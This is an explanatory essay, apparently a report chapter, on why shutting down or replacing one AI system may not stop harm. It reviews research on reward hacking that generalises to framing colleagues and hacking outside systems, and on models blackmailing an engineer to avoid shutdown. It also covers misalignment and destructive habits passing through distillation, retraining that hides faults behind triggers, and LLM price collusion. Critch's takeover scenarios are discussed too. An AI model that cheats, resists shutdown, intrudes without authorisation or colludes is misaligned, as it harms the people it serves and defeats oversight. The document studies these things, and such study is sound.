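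Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so an honest solution would usually fail. After only 24 training steps, the models that had discovered the shortcuts used them almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, a model acting as a trading assistant could invent a legal violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these situations, but models from the same training that never found the shortcuts did not, nor did models trained on a version with the loopholes closed.

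The usual explanation for why a model that learns to quit tests early might also frame a colleague is that it has read a great deal of human writing in which people who cheat also tend to lie and do harm. Rewarding the cheating therefore strengthens a whole character who would cheat. If this is right, the damage should shrink when cheating is not wrong in context. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, using what they call *inoculation prompts*. The model still cheated but showed far less of the other misconduct, whereas strict warnings against cheating made that misconduct worse. Anthropic says it now uses such prompts when training Claude, in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

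Jose and Stastny found the same benefit. Their inoculated models cheated but otherwise scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. However, they also mention another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. The remedy evidently depends on conditions that nobody has fully identified.

Anthropic researchers repeated the experiment at a much larger scale in August 2026. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from the company's production training that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key. The model they started from never attacked anyone without authorisation. Cheating does generalise, but not always to the same behaviour,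 since the trained model behaved well in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of the research sabotage that had appeared in 2025.

Qi and colleagues chose faulty environments to imitate a training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent cheating. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce a model that breaks into computers, but not that it caused any particular break-in. They describe it only as a plausible factor in the incidents of 2026.

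Training can also leave a fault in place by omission. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, but concluded that it came mostly from a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations where the model had no tools. When the model did have tools, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about machines that turn on people.

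### What outlives a withdrawn model

Even if the developer withdraws the model and shuts down every copy it runs, the text the model wrote remains. Developers often train one model on the output of another, which is called *distillation*. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the examples they used to correct Claude. They chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove.

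That was a sensible precaution, because a model can pass on traits through text that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. In some cases, the student then named cats as its favourite animal far more often than it had before training.

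The original explanation relied on the teacher and student having started with the same weights. When they have, any adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In one experiment, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training examples. Without that introduction, it did so in 13%, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

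Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on that last point. They produced the effect while adjusting all the weights of a very small model. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, data and architecture, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students came to prefer the chosen animal more than any student in the comparison group did. With different architectures, 14% did, and the typical gain among those students was 2.5 percentage points instead of 35.

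Two experiments with larger models found no transfer between families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two published models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student from a different family did not improve. For now, subliminal learning is mainly a problem for a developer that builds the replacement from the same base as the model it withdrew, which is also the cheapest way to build one.

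In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful habit can pass from one model to another as a fondness for cats can. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts even when archiving or suspending them would do. Then they recorded it doing safe office tasks, discarded every record that contained any of 25 patterns such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge", and trained a student model on the rest. When given a task such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The result varied from 9% to 60% between training runs, and some of the increase came from distillation itself, regardless of the teacher's habits. When the agents could look around first and a simulated system carried out their commands, the effect of distillation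 itself disappeared, but the student still showed the teacher's habit. It irreversibly destroyed something in a third of those episodes, compared with 6% for the original model.

It is hard to see what a company could filter out of training data to stop misalignment from passing between models. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a willingness to accept harm can pass through data with no harmful requests or refusals. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment passed from a teacher model to a student model even though the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it.

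Derivative models inherit much more than a hidden preference because they start from the withdrawn model's weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model that can process images with the text-only model from the same family that it appears to be based on. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The match was even closer between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but neither company had announced any connection, so someone who withdrew one of those models would have had no public reason to check the other.

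Published weights are the hardest to withdraw. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy, retrain and share them, and the developer can't shut those copies down. Jose and Stastny needed only the weights from Meta to turn Llama into a model that frames its colleagues.

### Why different firms' models fail alike

A customer who loses one company's model can switch to a competitor's. Switching helps less if the competitor's model has the same faults.

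Much of the research on this question goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). People had long worried that if everyone used the same algorithm, one unexpected shock could make them all fail together, as a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

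In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would receive the same one, with the same mistakes. The table gives invented values for the people the firms hire.

| First firm's ranking | Second firm's ranking | First hire | Second hire | Total |
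|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 70 | 66 | 136 |
| Own | Vendor's | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Vendor's | Own | 75 | 64 | 139 |
| Vendor's | Vendor's | 75 | 60 | 135 |

A firm does not know in advance whether it will hire first. If its rival uses its own ranking, the firm can expect 72.5 with the vendor's ranking (the average of 75 and 70) and 68 with its own. If the rival uses the vendor's, the firm can expect 67.5 with the vendor's and 67 with its own. The vendor's ranking is better whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it. Together they get 135, compared with 136 without the vendor. The second firm to hire gets the runner-up from the list the first firm used, when it could have used a separate ranking.

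Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate vendor produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

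The loss in the table is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But particular people can lose a lot even when the total loss is small. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with under 1% if the firms had decided independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so agreement about them isn't necessarily an error.

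Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner measure because they have right answers. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would produce 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how striking this agreement is, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people.

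Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting answers in a study of 38 models from 20 providers. To estimate how differently two models work, they measured how well a compression program could shrink the models' answers together, since two texts take up less space as a pair when they share more structure. Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The improvement is real but modest, given that there were half a million possible groups to choose from. Tieman and Markou think one reason is that today's models offer little diversity.

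*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more dramatic result for forecasting, but it deserves less weight. Across 568 yes-or-no questions about the future, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where an error is the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because their forecasts would be compared with the same outcomes.

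The proposed causes are much the same across these studies. Developers train on largely the same public internet data, use similar methods to make models helpful, and build on the same basic architecture. Tieman and Markou add that some models may have learned from each other's output. These are conjectures, and none of the studies separates one cause from another.

Shared faults are a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that such a failure looks like success to the people in charge, who see several reviewers reaching the same conclusion.

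Models from different companies also misbehave in similar ways when they act as agents. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had previously observed misconduct such as blackmail in models from across the industry. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), they add four newer failures, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. A customer who changes supplier after an incident may therefore get a different model with much the same problem. It remains unclear whether this misbehavior has a common cause or the models merely share a weakness.

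### What each wider step removes

Ending a run prevents only the harm that run would still have done. Withdrawing the model prevents further harm from every copy the developer controls, but leaves in place its past output, its derivatives, any published weights and the training process that produced it. The developer may also not control every agent involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one organisation can govern a whole system only if it runs all the agents in it. Where agents from several organisations meet under shared rules, or on the open internet with no common authority, each organisation can stop only its own agents.

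Retraining addresses the fault itself, but the results depend heavily on how it is done. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined a tempting but unethical option. Although these examples closely resembled the test situations, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the assistant declined, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and improved behaviour more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained directly on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

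Retraining can also hide a fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained models on programs with undisclosed security holes, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. In a related experiment, GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure programs and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% of the same questions when the prompt resembled a programming task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that further training with human feedback made their model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

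A developer also can't judge the repair by asking the model about it. Jose and Stastny tried to protect Llama in advance by training it on 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as useful to developers and compatible with good conduct. Llama's answers then supported this view, even when it was challenged. But after training that rewarded cheating, Llama scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misconduct scale, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

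A developer can also change the training method to prevent the fault in future models. Closing the loopholes worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but they had created the loopholes and knew where they all were. Qi and colleagues write that cheating is very hard to eliminate when a company uses a lot of reinforcement learning, and that eliminating it will probably get harder as models become more capable. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the gap between any score a developer can compute and what the developer wants, which a capable model will exploit.

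Inoculation prompts are meant for the cheating that remains, but they can also leave some misconduct in the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that sentences resembling the inoculation prompt, even ones with the opposite meaning, set off the misconduct again. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own output or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to what companies do. So a developer that closes the loopholes it can find and inoculates against the rest will probably produce better models, but its competitors' models will still have whatever faults their own training gives them.

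## Why competition keeps a process going when its members change

A developer that spends three months closing loopholes in its training releases its model three months late. If customers won't wait, it loses sales to a rival that skipped the work, and next time its managers may allow only one month. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how this kind of pressure can lead to the same result no matter which companies take part. Critch uses the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant.

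If something distracts one member of a group walking to a meal, the others carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. Critch calls this *robustness*. The people in front choose the route and those behind follow, but they can change places without changing where the group eats. This is *agent-agnosticism*, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on who fills which role. The robustness probably comes from a *control loop*, which corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. On the walk, the loop works because people can see the group and want to stay with it. In a market, competition provides the correction, because a company that holds back from doing what its rivals do loses customers until it copies them or closes.

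Critch adds that persuading everybody to eat elsewhere can be an easier way to keep one walker out of the restaurant than persuading that walker alone. He thinks that on some routes to an AI catastrophe, aligning or shutting down one system or company would similarly not be enough to prevent it, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. The walk illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it. Someone who really wants to go home can do so, and if only one person knows the way, the outing ends when that person leaves.

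Such processes can also do good. Critch cites highly reliable organisations, like the aircraft carriers the Berkeley researchers studied, where the routines that prevent accidents don't depend on any one sailor.

### The Production Web

Critch's main story is a longer version of the one about automated companies in *TASRA*. Software firms start selling an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, electricity and robots, and replace nearly all their staff. Because they sell goods very cheaply, nobody can show a court that they harm consumers. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the bank records of their transactions. Their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or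 merely keep them content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes who does what, but the pressure to produce, the replacement of people and the ending stay the same. In one variant, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs or lose importance. A much faster variant begins with bargaining programs that earn a new digital currency. By the second year, they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

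Critch's four stories reach the same ending by several routes, but they aren't evidence that any of the routes is likely. One reviewer, who ranked the post among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, was still not convinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can refuse to go along with a change. Both would weaken the control loop, because a company that held back would lose less, or lose it later.

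### What people can measure

Two years earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, he observes that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, which gives those pursuing measurable goals an advantage over people who are trying to work out what they want.

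The measurements match the real goals for a time, then stop matching them. The police reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies profit by serving customers, and later by manipulating them. People notice some of this and improve the measures, but improving them becomes too complicated for human reasoning and comes to rely on trial and error too. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong, and so perhaps no obvious point at which to make a decision.

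Competition plays a smaller part here than in Critch's stories. It explains why a state that tries to slow down soon falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano says the whole decline could happen if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its own user or operator wants. Critch's stories are meant to be possible even if researchers have largely solved it.

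### Two firms and a safety check

Incentives can matter more than who responds to them, as a small example shows. Two firms sell AI agents, and each decides whether to keep a slow safety check. The table lists the first firm's earnings, then the second's.

| | Second firm keeps its check | Second firm drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps its check | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| First firm drops its check | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

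If the second firm keeps its check, the first earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the second firm drops its check, the first earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. Dropping the check pays better either way. The second firm is in the same position, so both drop their checks and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

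If the second firm closes and a new one takes over its customers, the new firm faces the same four payoffs and drops its check too. Switching off either firm's AI system doesn't change this if the firm can buy another. A penalty of 2 for dropping the check would lead both firms to keep theirs. Dropping it would then earn 2 against a careful rival, compared with 3 for keeping it, and 0 against a careless rival, compared with 1. Any penalty above 1 would work if the regulator always notices a dropped check. If it notices only half the time, the penalty has to be above 2.

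The newcomer behaves like the old firm only if it cares only about these earnings. Owners who would give up more than 1 to keep the check, out of conscience or concern for their reputation, will keep it whatever the rival does. Competition can still weaken their firm. If both firms start with savings of 10 and the rival has dropped its check, the careful firm has 15 after five years and the rival has 30. Whether the careful firm survives depends on its owners' patience and on what the rival does with the extra money.

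Patience also matters when the same firms compete year after year. Suppose each firm keeps its check until the other drops its own, and then drops its check for good. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year's earnings at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. Two patient firms can therefore keep their checks without a regulator. Replacing one of them with an impatient firm would end the arrangement, so who the members are can matter even in this simple case.

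### A race between several teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) extended this kind of reasoning to a race to build the first very powerful AI. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

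In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount increases its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then lowering its safety has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution.

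Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
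| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. A higher *µ* makes it less likely, because skill then helps a team much more than cutting corners does. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can take few precautions without risking its lead.

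More teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Replacing one team with another changes nothing in this model because every team has the same enmity and draws its capability from the same range. Permanently removing a team does lower the risk. In the first column, with enmity at 1, going from five teams to four lowers it from 80% to 75%, and going from two to one eliminates it, since a team without rivals has no reason to hurry. The teams would also benefit from an agreement to take full precautions. In the top row, two teams that know nothing each have a one in four chance of building a successful AI, which would rise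 to one in two under such an agreement.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. The most important assumption is probably that caution only slows a team down. The model omits the benefit of caution to a company whose customers pay for reliability.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write several versions of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories and chose between the versions, and each model then trained on the version that most of the twenty preferred. In a second method, which the table shows, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version. GPT-4o checked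 the texts for false claims.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original model | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

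El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both increased. Harm rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama, which made fewer false claims on social media after training.

The figures in the paper's summary sound more dramatic. It reports a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, which is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. For elections, it reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but those figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. The increases are real but mostly small in absolute terms. People seem to share at least some of the simulated audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2% of the time.

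During training, each model competed only against its own alternative drafts. A monopolist that trained a model on its customers' approval would presumably get the same result. The experiment therefore supports Christiano's account, in which a measurable goal drifts away from the real one, more than it supports Critch's. Competition may explain why a company would train a model like this. Replacing Qwen with Llama tests whether the process continues when its members change, and four of the five kinds of harm still rose, while the fifth fell.

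### Replacing the sellers in a market

Economists have tested more directly what happens when the members of a group change, using simulated markets in which algorithms set prices. They worry that the sellers will stop competing and customers will pay more. Keeping prices high corresponds to keeping the safety check in the two-firm game, and undercutting corresponds to dropping it. Unlike in that game, outsiders want the arrangement that keeps prices high to fail.

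Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning algorithms consistently reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one of them undercuts the rest, a period of low prices follows, and then prices gradually return to the high level, which is a clear example of a control loop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language models reach high prices too, and quickly, although seemingly innocuous changes to their instructions substantially affected how high those prices were.

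In those experiments the sellers were all of one kind. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up markets with four sellers and varied which models ran them, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. On Lee's scale, 0% is the sellers' profit under ordinary competition and 100% is their profit as a single monopoly. Four copies of Claude reached 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT scored below zero because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. A market with one copy of each model reached 2%, and markets with two or more GPT sellers rarely settled on a price.

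So the outcome depended heavily on who took part. Whether a market was mixed or uniform did not clearly matter by itself. Mixed markets averaged 31% and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found something closer to a robust agent-agnostic process, in this case a useful one. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every possible way, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had brought prices down to roughly the cost of production. Language models could break this pattern, depending on how a company set them up. Agents that chose a price every round and saw their rivals' past prices could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. When agents worked from a summary of past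 results and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, prices moved towards the competitive level. Changing the agents therefore left the result of ordinary price competition largely the same only as long as they came from a certain class.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of the market as well as its members. Two patient sellers, both language models instructed to maximise long-run profit, kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 10% with one patient and one short-sighted seller, as the calculation about patience would suggest, and 7% when one seller had less data than the other. It was 36% with three patient sellers but only 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference: the figure was 21%.

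*Institutional AI* (2026) compared two ways to stop language models from dividing a market between them. According to Lee's summary, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rule did. That mechanism is the counterpart of the penalty in the two-firm example.

These results count against the idea that members hardly matter, but they don't refute Critch. In all of these markets, sellers stay in business however little they earn and nobody replaces them with a better model, so the part of the control loop that removes a company for holding back is missing. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek consistently earned more than the models it shared a market with and GPT earned less, so a shop owner using GPT would have had a good reason to switch. If owners could switch, markets that started with different sellers might end up much more alike.

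### Is this just misalignment?

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected to the Production Web soon after Critch published it. They think it describes ordinary misalignment in many companies at once. An aligned system serves its owners, and the owners in the story need food, water and air, so it is hard to see why aligned systems would let these run out.

Christiano accepts that an aligned company would automate, trade and produce as fast as any other, but he asks what it would do with the resources it gained. It could pay its shareholders, and it could tell its board where things were heading and ask for help reaching an agreement with the other companies. If farmland became scarce, it could put as much effort into securing land as other companies put into factories. If no company does any of this, their systems have stopped serving their owners. Critch's own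 text supports this reading, because it describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from early training.

A defender of the story might answer that a company that spends money on people will lose to one that reinvests everything. Christiano thinks it would lose very slowly. Suppose the average saver reinvests 99% of income and one person reinvests 95%. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second person's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share falls by only about 30%, which strengthens his point. In the two-firm game, however, the careful firm earns a quarter of what its rival does. Much of the disagreement is about which case is closer to reality.

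Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model, added that governments would intervene. He argued that a handful of states have the power to force companies to slow down. If those states' AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, their leaders would want to stop it for their own sake. But he agreed that competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

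Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and described how a board might lose control of a system that obeys it. At first the board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meeting. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this to keep pace with its rivals. Every board would prefer that they all keep meeting, but they never agree to do so.

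For Christiano, a central example of misalignment is a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving away from what they really want. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means. The remaining question is whether better alignment would make the meetings unnecessary. If the system could reliably work out what the board would have said, the board would lose little by skipping them. If it couldn't, each skipped meeting would sacrifice a safety check for speed, putting the board in the same position as the two firms.

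Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on alignment research, thought the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if either became much less severe. Critch agreed. Fixing either one would therefore prevent the disaster under the but-for test, so the test doesn't settle which one researchers should work on.

### Almost aligned, a million times

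Critch used arithmetic to explain why he distrusts a simple division into aligned and misaligned. One to the power of a million is still one, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. An almost perfectly aligned system may therefore be very different from a perfectly aligned one. Parfit made the same point about engineers who ignore risks of one in a million.

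The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to alignment only under several assumptions. It treats 0.9999 as the chance that a single decision turns out well, but a degree of alignment could equally mean that a system always pursues slightly different goals from the intended ones. It also treats the decisions as independent, but copies of one model tend to fail together. If they always did, there would be a 99.99% chance of no failures and a 0.01% chance of a million at once.

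The most important assumption is that one failure ruins everything and nobody can repair it. A million decisions at these odds produce about 100 failures on average. If people catch and repair 99% of them, one is left on average, and the chance that none is left is 37%. If they repair 99.9%, that chance rises to 90%. With repair, near-perfect alignment could be good enough. But the board gives up repair when it cancels its meetings, so the figure adds little to Critch's case unless competition really does lead people to give up repair.

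### How to recognise such a process

A group of AI systems can go wrong together without any process that keeps them going wrong. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study two sellers who rely on the same model. If that model is biased towards high prices, both sellers may charge them, and replacing one seller's model would then change that seller's prices. The systems' failures may also be unrelated.

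One could test whether the failures are separate, come from a shared model, or come from competition by replacing one member, leaving the incentives alone, and waiting. For example, ten companies might each have three serious AI incidents a year. One closes, and a careful newcomer with one incident a year takes over its customers. If the failures were separate, the total falls from 30 to 28 and stays there. If the cause was a model that all ten shared, the total also stays lower for as long as the newcomer uses a different one. If competition was the cause, the newcomer either drifts up to three incidents a year or loses its customers to companies that have three. This takes time, so a count taken in the first month would miss it.

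A second test is to change the incentives. Under strong competition, a penalty on one company mostly moves its business to the others, so the total number of failures stays about the same, while the same penalty on all ten reduces it. If the failures are separate, penalising one company removes that company's share of them.

Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who looked at places with two competing stations. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software simply charged more wherever it was installed, margins should have risen somewhat with one adopter. The increase seems to have come from how the two programs responded to each other.

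The whole Production Web would happen only once, so nobody could run such a test on it. The step that Critch's argument relies on is easier to observe. Companies could record how often a person reviews their AI agents' decisions. The control loop exists if companies that review less often gain customers, their rivals follow, and a company that brings the reviews back soon has to cut them again. If companies that keep their reviews also keep their customers, there is no such loop, at least in that industry.

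## How conduct spreads from one AI agent to another

A group of AI agents can keep a bad practice going without competitive pressure, by copying each other. Whether stopping one agent ends the practice depends on how many examples the others need to see before they join in. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of dependence for crowds that might riot. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before that person will. Thresholds differ because some people have more to gain from a riot, or less to fear from arrest.

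Suppose ten AI agents can see each other's work. One cheats whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. Another cheats once one agent has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which cheats once nine have. The first agent's cheating leads the second to cheat, their cheating leads the third to cheat, and so on until all ten have cheated. The table shows what happens if an engineer changes the group before work begins.

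| Thresholds in the group | Agents that cheat |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, without the agent at 1 | 1 of 9 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 11 of 11 |
| The same, without one of the agents at 1 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, without the agent at 0 | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the most willing of the remaining agents needs to see two others cheat before it will, but it sees only one. In the fourth row, the spare agent takes the removed agent's place.

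In general, when *m* agents have cheated, another will join if more than *m* agents have a threshold of *m* or lower. Removing an agent reduces that count by one at the agent's own threshold and at every higher value of *m*. The removal therefore stops the spread only if, at one of those values, exactly *m* + 1 agents had a threshold of *m* or lower. In the group of ten, this is true at every step, so removing the agent with threshold 4 would leave four cheaters. In the group of eleven, every step after the first has one more agent than it needs, so the engineer has to remove the agent that cheats first to stop the spread.

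The engineer also has to act in time. If the agents count cheats in a shared log, ending a run after it has cheated doesn't lower the count unless someone also deletes the entry.

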